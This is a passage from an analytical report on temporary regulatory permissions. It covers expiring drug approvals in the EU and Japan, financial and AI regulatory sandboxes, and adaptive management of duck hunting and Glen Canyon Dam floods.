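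Jazz was in the same position in 2026. The FDA had approved Zepzelca in October 2025 as a maintenance treatment at an earlier stage of lung cancer, and that use was driving the drug's sales growth, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Jazz Pharmaceuticals' Zepzelca fails Phase III overall survival endpoint in lung cancer* (2026). Jazz told investors that LAGOON's failure would not change its financial forecast for the year. But Makena and Pepaxto each had only one approved use in the United States, and their owners fought withdrawal.

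Avastin is an exception, because Genentech contested the loss of its breast cancer indication for 11 months even though it also sold the drug for other cancers. In the other direction, many companies have given up a drug's only use without appealing. The FDA's *Withdrawn CDER Product-Specific Guidances* (2026) shows that the approvals of Ocaliva, the myeloma drug Farydak and the bile duct cancer drug Truseltiq all ended through the voluntary procedure. Ipsen gave up both uses of Tazverik once the danger was clear.

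Companies therefore seem more willing to accept the withdrawal of one use when the drug has others, but three contested cases are too few to show how much this matters. The money at stake in the disputed use may better predict whether a company will fight. Jazz had little to lose, while Amgen is defending Tavneos as its sales rise. But this does not explain why Oncopeptides contested the withdrawal of Pepaxto, which it had stopped selling in the United States 20 months before the FDA's formal proposal. The company may have hoped to return with a narrower approval, or to protect the drug's reputation in the European Union, where it remained authorised.

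## Permissions that end unless renewed

Lawmakers use expiry dates partly to spare regulators disputes like the FDA's over Makena and Pepaxto. Because the permission ends if nobody acts, its holder must ask for an extension and justify it.

How well this works depends on whether the permission stays valid while the agency considers a renewal application. If it lapses on its expiry date, a slow agency can deprive patients of a good drug they need. Lawmakers usually avoid this by letting the permission continue until the agency decides. But then a holder who applies on time can keep selling past the expiry date, which only determines when the review starts.

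### Translarna

A conditional marketing authorisation in the European Union lasts one year and can be renewed. Translarna (ataluren) received one on 31 July 2014 and kept it for almost eleven years. The drug treats boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy caused by a "nonsense" mutation, which makes cells stop building the muscle protein dystrophin before it is complete. Translarna is supposed to help the cells read past the mutation. The evidence was uncertain in 2014, so the manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, had to confirm the benefit in further studies.

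The first of these failed, according to *Translarna* by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), but its results suggested that boys whose walking was already getting worse might respond better. In 2016 the EMA's medicines committee asked for a second trial focused on this group. The trial enrolled 360 patients and compared Translarna with a placebo for 72 weeks. Among the 185 patients in this group, the distance they could walk in six minutes fell by 82 metres on Translarna and 90 metres on the placebo. A difference that small could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.36).

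Translarna's comparison with placebo took longer than the authorisation's one-year term, even without counting recruitment. A renewal could therefore fall due when the only new thing to judge was whether the company was making progress with its study. For most of the drug's life, the yearly expiry date served as a progress check, and the authorisation remained in force even after the first study failed.

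When the committee did turn against the drug, it took 18 months to end the authorisation.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2023 | EMA's committee recommends against renewal |
| 25 January 2024 | The committee confirms its opinion after PTC asks for a re-examination |
| 24 May 2024 | The European Commission, which makes the final decision, sends the case back |
| 27 June 2024 | The committee adopts a new negative opinion |
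| October 2024 | The committee confirms it after a second re-examination |
| 28 March 2025 | The Commission refuses to renew, and the authorisation ends |

The Commission asked whether the data were complete enough to support a conclusion and whether additional evidence changed the assessment. EMA (2024) describes this evidence, which came from three publications. One pooled data from three trials that the committee had already assessed, another measured how far 12 clinicians agreed about using Translarna, and the third described a new patient registry. The last two contained no new data on whether the drug worked. A court judgment of March 2024 had also led EMA to convene a new group of expert advisers, so part of the assessment would have been repeated anyway.

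The authorisation remained valid until the Commission decided. It ended 561 days after the first negative opinion, more than twice the 231 days the FDA took to rule on Pepaxto after proposing withdrawal. Of the three contested American cases, only Makena's took longer. The European regulators also did much the same work as the FDA, setting out the case against the drug, answering the company's objections twice and hearing from parents at every stage.

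The burden of proof rested with PTC. The committee had to find only that Translarna's benefit was unconfirmed, not that the drug was useless. But FDA officials took the same view of who bore the burden for Makena, whose approval had no expiry date, so this advantage doesn't depend on having one.

A long provisional period also produces evidence that tends to favour the holder. PTC submitted a comparison of boys in a registry who had taken Translarna for an average of 5.5 years with untreated boys in an older registry. The treated boys seemed to keep walking for longer. The committee gave this little weight because the two groups differed in several ways and the untreated boys had mostly been followed in earlier years. But parents may find years of apparently slower decline more persuasive than a failed trial.

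Non-renewal didn't end all use of the drug. PTC Therapeutics (2025) reported that the Commission had pointed to two provisions of EU law that individual countries could use to keep the drug available. One covers patients already taking a medicine that has been withdrawn, and the other covers doctors who order an unauthorised medicine for a particular patient. France decided on 17 June 2025 to end its special reimbursement of Translarna, according to Institut de Myologie's *DMD* (2025). In Britain, which has licensed its own medicines since 2021, the drug remained approved at the time, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna (ataluren)*.

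The EU has since rewritten its pharmaceutical law. The new regulation enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most changes will apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

### Japan's time-limited approvals

Since 2014, Japan's health ministry (MHLW) has been able to approve a regenerative product, such as a cell or gene therapy, for a single term of up to seven years if trials suggest that it works and its side effects are not out of proportion to its benefits. The company must collect data from patients while it sells the product, then apply again for full approval. The initial approval expires if the data do not confirm that the product works, according to the ministry's *Guidance for Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2024).

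HeartSheet was the first product approved this way, in September 2015. Technicians grew muscle cells from a patient's thigh into thin sheets, and surgeons opened the chest and laid five sheets on the failing heart. Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*, point out that the original evidence was weak. The trial had seven patients and no comparison group. Half a year after surgery, the heart's pumping had not changed in five patients and had got worse in the other two.

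The manufacturer, Terumo, had five years to follow at least 60 treated patients and 120 others. Halfway through, it had recruited fewer than ten, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*. Contracts with hospitals had taken longer than expected. In January 2019 the ministry extended the period from five years to eight. The seven-year limit applies only to the first grant, and the law provides separately for extensions.

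Slow recruitment had therefore given the product more time on the market. The extra time may have been the only way to find out whether HeartSheet worked, since ending the approval in 2020 would have left it untested. But it also meant that a company had less to fear from missing its deadline. The treatment cost about ¥14.8 million, and patients paid part of that, so they were helping to fund the study.

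Terumo applied for full approval on 7 September 2023, shortly before the extended eight-year term ended. MHLW's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) states that surgeons had taken muscle from 60 patients but implanted sheets in only 49, mainly because the cells grown for nine of the others did not meet the specifications. The study was designed to detect a very large effect, a rise in two-year survival from 75 to 95 percent, counting only deaths from heart disease. It did not show that the treated patients survived longer than the comparison group, and the ministry's advisers rejected the application in July 2024. Terumo stopped sales the day after the first of two panels voted, about ten months after the term ended.

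Hakariya and colleagues think the regulators ended the permission properly but were wrong to grant it to a product with no sign of benefit. The ministry's report maintains that the original presumption was "not inappropriate".

Collategene, a gene therapy for ulcers caused by blocked arteries, left the scheme before HeartSheet, the scheme's first product. It received a five-year approval in March 2019, and its developer applied for full approval in May 2023. AnGes' *当社製品の独占的販売権許諾契約の終了に関するお知らせ* (2024) explains that the approval expired after the company withdrew that application, and sales ended in June 2024. Data from patients treated after the 2019 approval had not reproduced the earlier trial results.

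In this case the permission ended by default when the company stopped asking for renewal, so nobody had to propose a withdrawal, hold a hearing or prove anything. By contrast, Pepaxto's manufacturer stopped selling the drug in the United States in 2021, but its approval remained valid until the FDA finished its withdrawal case in 2024.

The third product to reach the end of its term will probably stay on the market. Stemirac, made from a patient's own bone marrow cells, treats spinal cord injuries. It received a seven-year approval in December 2018, after a trial with no comparison group in which 12 of 13 patients improved. The manufacturer, Nipro, applied for full approval six weeks before the term ended in December 2025. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初* that a ministry panel backed the application on 15 October 2026. The health minister said no other product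 had moved from a time-limited approval to a full one.

The panel met in private, and three days later neither the company nor the ministry had published the results. The study compared 27 treated patients with the most severe injuries to 54 untreated patients, and 63 treated patients with less severe injuries to 125 untreated patients. Some people with spinal injuries improve without treatment, so the value of these comparisons depends on how well the untreated patients were matched to the treated ones.

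Only two approvals have ended and one product is nearly confirmed, so the record is too short to judge the scheme. Five more approvals were running in March 2026, with terms ending between 2028 and 2032. They include Elevidys, the gene therapy that the FDA stopped and then partly restored, and two products made from iPS cells, which are ordinary cells returned to an early, flexible state. Science Japan notes that the iPS trials were also small.

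### How a sandbox test begins and ends

A regulatory sandbox limits how many customers a firm can serve as well as how long its permission lasts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened one for financial firms in June 2016, and regulators elsewhere copied the idea.

A firm applies with a plan for its test and must show that the product is new, would benefit consumers, needs a sandbox test and is ready for one. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out the current procedure. Officials screen the application in two to three weeks and aim to finish a full assessment in another eight to twelve weeks. Rejected firms cannot appeal. A firm without a licence then applies for a restricted authorisation, which lets it do only what the plan allows, up to an agreed volume of business. Tests usually last about six months, and the firm has three months afterwards to submit a final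 report.

If the test goes well, the firm can apply to have the restrictions removed. By default, the firm stays small. This is milder than an expiry date because customers don't lose the service when the test ends, but the firm still needs permission to grow from a trial into a mass-market business.

The FCA also required every firm to write an exit plan, so that the test could end at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Other safeguards depended on the product. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if the money was lost. A qualified adviser usually checked financial advice given by software. One firm that promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days, or lend the customers 95 percent of the value without interest, had to hold enough extra capital to honour the promise.

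The sandbox received 146 applications in its first year and accepted 50. By the time of the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 41 firms had begun testing. Three quarters of the firms in the first group completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those were moving towards a wider launch. About a third of the firms that tested changed their business model substantially. Only one firm used its exit plan, and it did so because too few customers had signed up.

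These figures are better evidence about getting products to market than about withdrawing them. The FCA was assessing its own scheme, and it had picked promising firms. It reported no test that anyone stopped because customers were being hurt, so the exit plans had not been tried where they would matter most. Still, a firm with a few hundred customers and money set aside for refunds is much easier to close than one with a million customers and no plan.

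Sandboxes differ in how much law they suspend. The FCA can waive some of its own rules, but it used restricted authorisation more than any other tool, and this still required firms to meet the conditions for a licence in proportion to their test. Some firms could not. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance, for example, usually lacked the capital to become insurers and had to work with an established one. A firm in a scheme like this gets advice and a quicker path into the ordinary rules, and it already complies with most of them when the test ends.

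A scheme Arizona created in 2018 lets firms test financial products without a state licence. A test can last two years and normally reach up to 10,000 residents. The state can extend it only once, by up to one year, to give the firm time to obtain a licence.

A trial can also end without a licence. The regulator may learn that the rule itself was the problem and change it for everyone, or the firm may wind down its product, repay its customers and leave. A regulator can also keep the scheme but narrow it. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court began letting approved businesses offer legal services in ways that its rules otherwise forbade, such as through firms part-owned by non-lawyers. The court planned a two-year pilot, then extended it to seven years. In 2024 it tightened the entry conditions to favour businesses that would reach people who could not otherwise get legal help. Businesses already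 admitted had to meet the new conditions too, even though nobody had shown that they were harming clients on a large scale.

### Why temporary permissions last

England's rental e-scooter trials show how a temporary permission can be extended several times without a permanent decision. The trials began in July 2020 and were supposed to last about a year, but ministers extended them to 2022, then to May 2024, May 2026 and May 2028. Privately owned e-scooters remained illegal on public roads throughout. Permanent rules needed legislation, which successive governments put off, while an extension needed only a much smaller administrative step.

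In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes two kinds of temporary law. A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. An experimental law tries out a rule on a limited group for a limited time so that legislators can evaluate it. An experimental law needs a question and a way of answering it, which a sunset clause may lack because legislators often add one to win votes for a measure that would otherwise fail.

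That origin helps to explain why so many sunset clauses do not end the measures they cover. The measure had enough support to pass the first time, and by the expiry date it also has people who depend on it. By the end of an e-scooter trial, companies have bought fleets, councils have marked out parking bays and commuters have changed how they travel, so all of them would notice if it ended. The people who would gain from its end, such as pedestrians who dislike scooters on the pavement, lose only a little each day and are harder to organise. This is a small-scale example of the entrenchment Collingridge described, and it can happen before a single permission expires.

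Weak evidence adds to the effect. When a trial ends without a clear answer, giving the holder more time seems reasonable, as it did for HeartSheet. A holder who expects this has little reason to hurry. A regulator can weaken the incentive to delay by fixing the question and the method before the permission starts, and by capping the total time, including extensions. It can also close the permission to new users while a renewal is in dispute. For Translarna, that would have protected boys already on the drug from a sudden stop, without adding more patients during the 18 months of argument. The failed trials gave little reason to expect that those new patients would benefit, though some might have.

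### Sandboxes for AI

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies the same idea to artificial intelligence by requiring each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with others. These sandboxes are mostly of the advisory type. Officials supervise the developer, give guidance and write an exit report that the developer can use to help show compliance. A developer who follows the agreed plan and the guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines but remains liable for harm to others. Officials can suspend a test if they find a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

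The Act also has rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. A test can last six months and be extended once for six more. The developer must ensure that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Few sandbox rules require this. Most limit how long a product is used but don't cover what happens to decisions it has already made, such as a refused loan.

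American schemes go further in suspending rules, and they vary widely in how long the suspension can last.

| Scheme | First term | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI learning laboratory (2024 law) | Up to 12 months | Up to 12 months more |
| Texas's AI sandbox (2025 law) | Up to 36 months | Possible for good cause |
| Federal SANDBOX Act (bill of September 2025) | 2 years | Renewable, up to 10 years in total |

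Utah's legislators put a sunset clause on the law that created the laboratory. The law was due to expire in May 2025, but they extended it to July 2027.

The federal bill, introduced by Senator Ted Cruz, would let AI companies ask for waivers from federal regulations. The waivers could last up to ten years, which is twenty times as long as a typical FCA test, about as long as Translarna was on the market, and much longer than most AI products have existed. A company could build its whole business around a waiver, and customers could come to rely on that business, before anyone had to decide whether the rule should apply.

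The bill would also presume that an agency had no objection to an application if it failed to answer in time. An overworked agency would then grant exemptions by doing nothing, whereas under an expiry date its inaction would end them. A company would still have to apply for each renewal, but the expiry date would lose most of its effect if the same presumption applied to renewals.

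## Adaptive management: revising a policy by planned trials

Expiry dates forced regulators to decide whether to renew Translarna and extend HeartSheet before the studies had produced a clear answer. Adaptive management, which ecologists developed for fisheries, forests and rivers, means managing a natural system through planned trials and using the results to revise the policy.

The ecologist C. S. Holling set out adaptive management in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed the theory in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). Managers have to set catch limits and water levels long before anyone fully understands the fishery or river, and they can learn some of what they need to know only by changing something on a large scale.

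### What a trial teaches

Suppose the managers of a marsh want its ducks to have more good nesting seasons. They are considering lowering the water each spring, but their biologists disagree about what would happen. Some think shallow water would make food easier to reach, so the probability of a good season would be 0.8. Others think it would let foxes walk to the nests, which would cut the probability to 0.3.

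The managers treat these views as rival models and give each a weight of 0.5. They lower the water, count the nests and find that the season was good. By Bayes's rule, the weight on the food model becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

A second good season raises the weight to about 0.88. A bad first season would have lowered it to 0.22. The managers then use the new weights to choose the next year's water level, and the cycle of action, monitoring and updating repeats.

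The value of learning can change which action is best. Suppose that the present water level gives a good season with probability 0.6 whichever model is right. Lowering the water gives an average probability of 0.55, so managers who care only about next season will keep the present level. But if they lower the water and the season is good, the probability of another good season at the low level rises to 0.66, so they can keep it there. If the season is bad, they can return to the old level and its probability of 0.6. Averaged over both outcomes, each later season is good with probability 0.635. The trial therefore lowers the probability of a good season by 0.05 in the first year and raises it by 0.035 in each later year, so it is worthwhile if the managers have at least two later seasons in which to use the result.

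This is the option value that Arrow and Fisher described, except that the managers have to give something up to get the information. The value depends on being able to raise the water again. If lowering it changed the marsh permanently, the managers would get an average of 0.55 every season, whatever they learned.

In passive adaptive management, managers act on their best current estimate and watch what happens. Passive managers would leave the marsh alone, and the weights would stay at 0.5 because both models make the same prediction for the present water level. In active adaptive management, managers choose actions partly to learn from the results, so they would lower the water. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, caution that the active approach can harm part of the system for the sake of knowledge, and that passive management is the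 sensible choice when more information would barely improve the results.

Both approaches differ from trial and error, in which managers change a policy when it seems to be failing. Without a prediction to compare with the outcome, they can't easily tell whether a bad result came from the policy or the weather.

### Duck hunting in the United States

The usual example of successful adaptive management is the regulation of duck hunting in the United States. After a political controversy over the rules in 1994, the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted the approach for the 1995 season. It focused on the mallard, which accounts for a large share of the ducks hunters shoot.

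Biologists had long disagreed about how hunting affects duck populations. Hunting deaths might be additive, with every duck shot being one more death, or compensatory, with fewer ducks dying of other causes after the hunting season, which makes up for some of the losses. Biologists were also unsure how much crowding slows breeding. The biologist Jim Nichols explains in the Ducks Unlimited Podcast's *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 11* that the Service used four models that combined different accounts of deaths and births.

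Each spring, crews fly over the breeding grounds and count ducks and ponds. Other crews put numbered bands on ducks before the hunting season. Hunters' reports of the banded birds they shoot show what share of the population hunting removes. The Service compared each model's prediction with the next spring's count and gave more weight to the models that had predicted more accurately.

Officials choose from a short, fixed list of options. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) gives the options for the Mississippi Flyway, one of four regions based on migration routes, and the share of the mid-continent's adult male mallards that hunters would shoot under each.

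| Rules | Season | Daily limit per hunter | Expected share shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | None | 0.9% |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 ducks, at most 2 of them mallards | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 ducks, at most 4 of them mallards | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 ducks, at most 4 of them mallards | 11.1% |

The Service calculates in advance which option would give the largest total harvest over the long term, which requires keeping the population healthy. It puts the results in a table with one option for each combination of mallard and pond numbers, depending on the previous year's rules. For the 2025 season, with 5 million ponds, the table set liberal rules at 5.25 million mallards, moderate rules at 5 million, restrictive rules at 4.5 million and no hunting at 4 million. The 2024 survey had found 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the rules were liberal.

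The cycle has continued for three decades partly because, by law, hunting regulations expired at the end of each season, and there could be no hunting the next autumn unless the Service issued new ones. Hunters and state agencies therefore had a strong interest in finishing the process. They had also agreed beforehand on the objective and the set of regulations to choose from, which left less to argue about each year. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), neither the Service nor the regional councils of state agencies have recommended departing from the prescribed rules for the general duck season since 1995.

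But the prescribed rules have never been unwelcome to hunters. The Arkansas Game and Fish Commission notes that the liberal framework has been in place throughout, and it applies again in 2026–27. In spring 2025 the survey crews found dry prairie, and Outdoor News (2025) reported much talk of restrictive seasons, but the total number of ducks was almost unchanged. Mallards fell to 5.9 million in the 2026 survey, 26 percent below the long-term average, according to HuntingLife, but Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl season outlook mallards are down habitat is hope* still forecasts liberal rules for 2027–28. Nobody knows whether hunters and states would accept a much shorter general season as readily.

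Some evidence from other species suggests that the method can restrict hunting. The Service's separate programme for scaup, a diving duck, prescribed restrictive rules in both 2024 and 2025.

Using the same rules every year also limits what the Service can learn about mallards. It has no experience with the moderate and restrictive options under this programme, so it must estimate how many mallards hunters would shoot under them. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005), the evidence that hunting deaths were additive was still inconclusive after about ten years of updating, with a weight of 58 percent. In 2020 the Service replaced the mallard models with one that estimates the effect of hunting on survival directly. It still updates the estimates each year, but it does not vary the seasons to improve them. At a 2023 meeting of the federal and state experts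 who oversee the programme, some regretted that it had not emphasised experiments more.

At the same meeting, two of the programme's scientists described an "emerging crisis". The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report 2023* (2024) records that the survey branch's operating budget had fallen by 21 percent since 2015, and that the agency had about half as many pilots as seven or eight years earlier. The branch that analyses the data had lacked a chief for almost three years. The monitoring programme was short of money even though the Service's two surveys of hunters cost it about $785,000 a year and the hunting they help to regulate generates about $2.7 billion in economic activity.

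In August 2026 the Service also replaced its annual regulations with a memorandum that normally lasts three years. It wanted to save time, because it had been publishing its final rules only a week before the season, on average. It will still survey the ducks and consult the tables every year, and will issue a new memorandum early if the tables indicate a change. But if officials fail to issue one, the old limits will presumably stay in force, whereas before there would have been no hunting season without new regulations.

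### How often managers run the trials

Few other programmes have lasted as long. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) reviewed 25 planning exercises he had taken part in over 20 years. Seven led to large experiments, but only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other exercises, nobody could find a practical experiment to run. The rest either ended with no visible product or never got past refining their models.

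Ten years later, Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, considered more than 100 attempts. Most had failed in the sense that nobody carried out an experimental programme.

Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in ecology and related fields. Only 61 claimed to describe it in action, covering 54 projects. Of these, 27 reported quantitative results and 13 compared their results with an underlying model. The 13 included the duck programme and the one at Glen Canyon Dam, and most had lasted ten years or less.

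These counts may be too pessimistic. Managers have less reason than academics to publish, and another 58 articles described projects that were just starting. The label also doesn't reliably describe what people are doing. *Adaptive management where are we now* quotes some researchers who call the approach well established and others who report high failure rates. Westgate and colleagues think ecologists overuse the term, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, Walters's experience and the published record both suggest that most plans never reach a well-designed trial.

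### Why the trials do not happen

Monitoring is often the first part of adaptive management to be dropped. A California law required an adaptive approach to evaluating the state's marine protected areas. Many people took part in choosing the sites, but Walters says in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that few showed interest in the monitoring needed to find out which areas were doing any good. In his 2007 review, he also blames decision makers who would not admit uncertainty and a lack of people willing to do the hard work of running a complicated programme.

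Some agencies kept improving their computer models instead of running a trial. This is safer for everyone involved, but Walters warns that a more detailed model may predict no better, because each added quantity is estimated from less data. For example, a model of a fish population multiplies the number of eggs by a chain of survival rates, so if one rate is twice what it should be, the predicted number of young fish will also be twice what it should be.

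Managers also fear losses from the trial itself. Walters and his colleague Hilborn once recommended reducing fishing for sockeye salmon throughout Canada's Fraser River, to test whether the stocks would grow much larger. Government biologists proposed limiting the trial to one or a few spawning sites, which would cost the fishing industry far less. Walters and Hilborn objected that salmon might recolonise abandoned sites only if numbers rose across the whole river.

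They had evidence from another species in the same river. A landslide in the early twentieth century had nearly wiped out the pink salmon upstream. A few thousand reappeared in one tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper river. A small trial is easier to reverse, but it can miss effects that appear only on a large scale, much as a phase 3 drug trial can miss a rare injury.

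Some of the opposition comes from conservationists. An endangered species may have prospered under the old management, so a trial meant to restore the wider ecosystem could threaten it. Walters found that these conflicts among environmental interests had become a bigger barrier than those between conservation and industry. Better monitoring cannot settle the environmental conflicts, because the two sides want different results.

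Trials are even less attractive when responses are slow and noisy. In the marsh, if the food model is right, its weight will take about six seasons on average to reach 95 percent. If the two models had predicted a good season with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, it would take about 150 seasons. Managers can sometimes learn faster by treating several sites differently at the same time, but they can't do this on a river with one dam.

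### Triggers fixed in advance

An agency can also promise to adapt to avoid making a firm commitment. *Adaptive Management and NEPA in the Courts* (Hart, Glicksman and Peyronnin, 2018) notes that sceptics suspect agencies of using the method to put off decisions. *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Fischman and Ruhl, 2010) urges agencies not to use it to dodge burdensome procedures, legal standards and arguments with the public. Fischman and Ruhl think a simplified version can work and survive in court if agencies apply it with discipline.

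A federal court in California rejected one such plan in 2007, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne*. The Fish and Wildlife Service had relied on the plan to conclude that pumping water out of the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta would not jeopardise the delta smelt, a small threatened fish. When a listed warning sign appeared, a group of biologists would meet and could recommend measures such as less pumping, but managers could reject the recommendation. The judge ruled that the plan was too uncertain to protect the fish because it required meetings but not action.

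Supporters of adaptive management answer that an agency can fix its triggers in advance. An effective trigger specifies a measurement, a threshold and a required action. The smelt plan set thresholds but required no actions, while the duck tables assign a set of hunting rules to every possible survey result. *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (Fischman and Ruhl, 2016) reports that courts have overturned some loose plans and demanded more rigorous analysis. It also describes a lasting mismatch between the flexibility adaptive management needs and the legal requirements for public participation and final decisions. Fixed triggers reduce this mismatch because the public can debate the whole table before anyone knows which part will apply.

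Triggers still depend on the data. When the pandemic cancelled the duck survey in 2020 and 2021, the Service had to use model predictions instead of counts in the tables. Triggers can also be wrong. In 2002 the number of pintails, another duck, fell to a record low and breeding prospects were poor, so the Service imposed tighter limits than its pintail strategy prescribed. It did so again in 2003 and revised the strategy in 2004.

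People may also want to move a threshold when it is about to have consequences they dislike. In 2003, at the request of the regional councils, the Service agreed not to close the duck season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. Five years later it stopped counting Alaskan birds in this population and first lowered the threshold to 5.25 million. In simulations, closed seasons became 70 percent more frequent with that threshold, so the Service chose 4.75 million. It had a fair technical reason, because it calculated that the strategy would then perform as it had when Alaskan birds were counted, but it looked for another figure only after finding that the first would lead to more closures.

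The 2026 rule makes it harder to loosen hunting limits than to tighten them. Officials can set stricter limits than a table prescribes if an urgent biological problem arises, and explain their reasons in the memorandum. They must revise the table through a formal rulemaking before allowing more hunting than it permits.

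## Glen Canyon Dam: three decades of experimental floods

Glen Canyon Dam stands on the Colorado River in northern Arizona, about 15 miles upstream of the Grand Canyon. Between 1996 and 2023, its operators released nine artificial floods to rebuild the canyon's sandbars, and scientists used the results to revise the rules for later floods. Unlike the duck tables, the trigger at Glen Canyon does not require action. When the river has enough sand for a flood, the Secretary of the Interior can still decline it, and since 2017 officials have passed up more floods than they have run.

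### What the dam changed

Before the dam closed in 1963, spring snowmelt and autumn storms sent muddy floods down the canyon, as Grand Canyon Trust's *How Grand Canyon High-flow Experiments Work* describes. The floods built sandbars, which support riverside plants and give rafters somewhere to camp. Wind also blows sand from the bars onto archaeological sites, which helps cover them.

Sand from upstream now settles in Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam. The sand supply below the dam comes from tributaries and is less than 5 percent of what it was before the dam. Ordinary releases for power and water delivery wash sand away but rarely rise high enough to deposit any on top of the sandbars.

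The dam also changed the water's temperature. When Lake Powell is full, the turbines draw from far below the surface, and the water comes out too cold for native fish such as the humpback chub to breed well. As the lake has fallen, the warm surface layer has come closer to the turbine intakes. Smallmouth bass, a predator introduced to the lake for sport fishing, live in that layer. They now pass through the dam into a river that is often warm enough for them to spawn, and they threaten the chub.

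### Who decides

The Grand Canyon Protection Act of 1992 requires the Secretary of the Interior to operate the dam in a way that protects and improves the canyon's natural and cultural resources and its value to visitors. It also requires long-term monitoring. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, describes how the resulting programme is organised in *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program*. In January 1997 the Secretary set up an advisory group of people with competing interests in the river. A science centre does the research and monitoring, and a technical group works out the details.

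The advisory group's charter, included in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Work Group Meeting* (2026), provides for 21 voting seats. Seven go to the states that share the river, six to Native American tribes, and two each to environmental groups, the recreation industry and buyers of the dam's electricity. The federal power agency and Arizona's wildlife department have one each. The group can only advise, and it ends every two years unless the Secretary renews its charter.

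The Act leaves in place the agreements that divide the river among the states and Mexico. The programme can therefore change when water leaves the dam during a year, but not the amount users are entitled to.

### How a flood works

A high-flow experiment, the official name for one of these floods, usually starts with storms that wash sand into the Colorado from the Paria River, a tributary that joins it at the head of the canyon. Scientists keep a running sand budget for each stretch of the river by measuring how much sand arrives and how much leaves. If enough has built up, they use a model to work out how large and how long a flood the sand could support.

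A team from federal agencies and the seven states then considers the likely effects on fish, cultural sites, power and water levels. Officials also consult the tribes. The team makes a recommendation, and the Interior Department decides. If it approves the flood, operators run the turbines and open the river outlet works, a set of pipes about 100 feet below the turbine intakes. Water released through these pipes generates no electricity.

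The high water lifts sand off the riverbed and drops it in eddies along the banks. When the flow falls, the new deposits stand above the usual waterline. Topping, Grams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management*, explain that building these deposits requires high water and plenty of fairly fine sand on the bed.

The most recent flood lasted three days, from 24 to 27 April 2023. Releases reached 39,500 cubic feet per second, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan*, about five times the river's median flow before the dam. If the outlet pipes carried 15,000 cubic feet per second for 72 hours, and that water would otherwise have fallen about 115 metres through turbines, the dam lost roughly 30 gigawatt-hours of generation. Replacing that at $50 per megawatt-hour would cost about $1.5 million.

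### What the floods taught

Before the first flood, in 1996, planners thought that sand from the tributaries would build up on the riverbed over several years, so they did not time the flood to follow an influx of new sand. Little sand had come in that year, and fairly high releases from the dam had been carrying it off. The flood built some bars by scouring sand from the lower parts of eddies. At two sites with coarse sand on the bed, the bars lost 90 percent of their volume above the level the river reaches at 8,000 cubic feet per second.

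When scientists reanalysed all the sand measurements, they found that tributary sand did not accumulate from year to year at moderate or high releases. In 2002 they recommended testing floods soon after large deliveries of sand from the Paria. The 2004 flood followed such a delivery, and bars grew in the upper half of Marble Canyon, the first part of the Grand Canyon. But there was too little sand to restore every bar at once, so the researchers proposed repeating the floods to see whether the gains would accumulate. A 2008 flood followed a large delivery from the Little Colorado River, which joins further downstream. Of the three early floods, it helped the bars below that point the most.

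The first three floods were spread over 12 years. In 2012 the Interior Department adopted a standing protocol that let officials approve a flood whenever there was enough sand and other conditions were suitable. Floods followed in November 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2016. *Building Sandbars in the Grand Canyon* (Grams, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) reported that annual floods were rebuilding the sandbars.

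Some of the gains lasted for most of a year. Topping and colleagues looked at 12 sandbars in Marble Canyon that surveyors had measured 11 months after each flood from 2012 to 2014. Over those three years, nine of the 12 gained sand. But the bars kept eroding between floods, so the gains depended on repeating the floods regularly.

Regular floods stopped soon afterwards. There was enough sand for a flood five times from 2012 to 2016, and officials ran four floods. There was enough sand five times again from 2017 to 2025, but they ran only two, in 2018 and 2023. Topping and colleagues divide the canyon into five stretches. The net result was positive in all five during the first period but in only two during the second. The weather and ordinary releases also differed between the periods, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the difference fits the measurements of how bars grow and erode.

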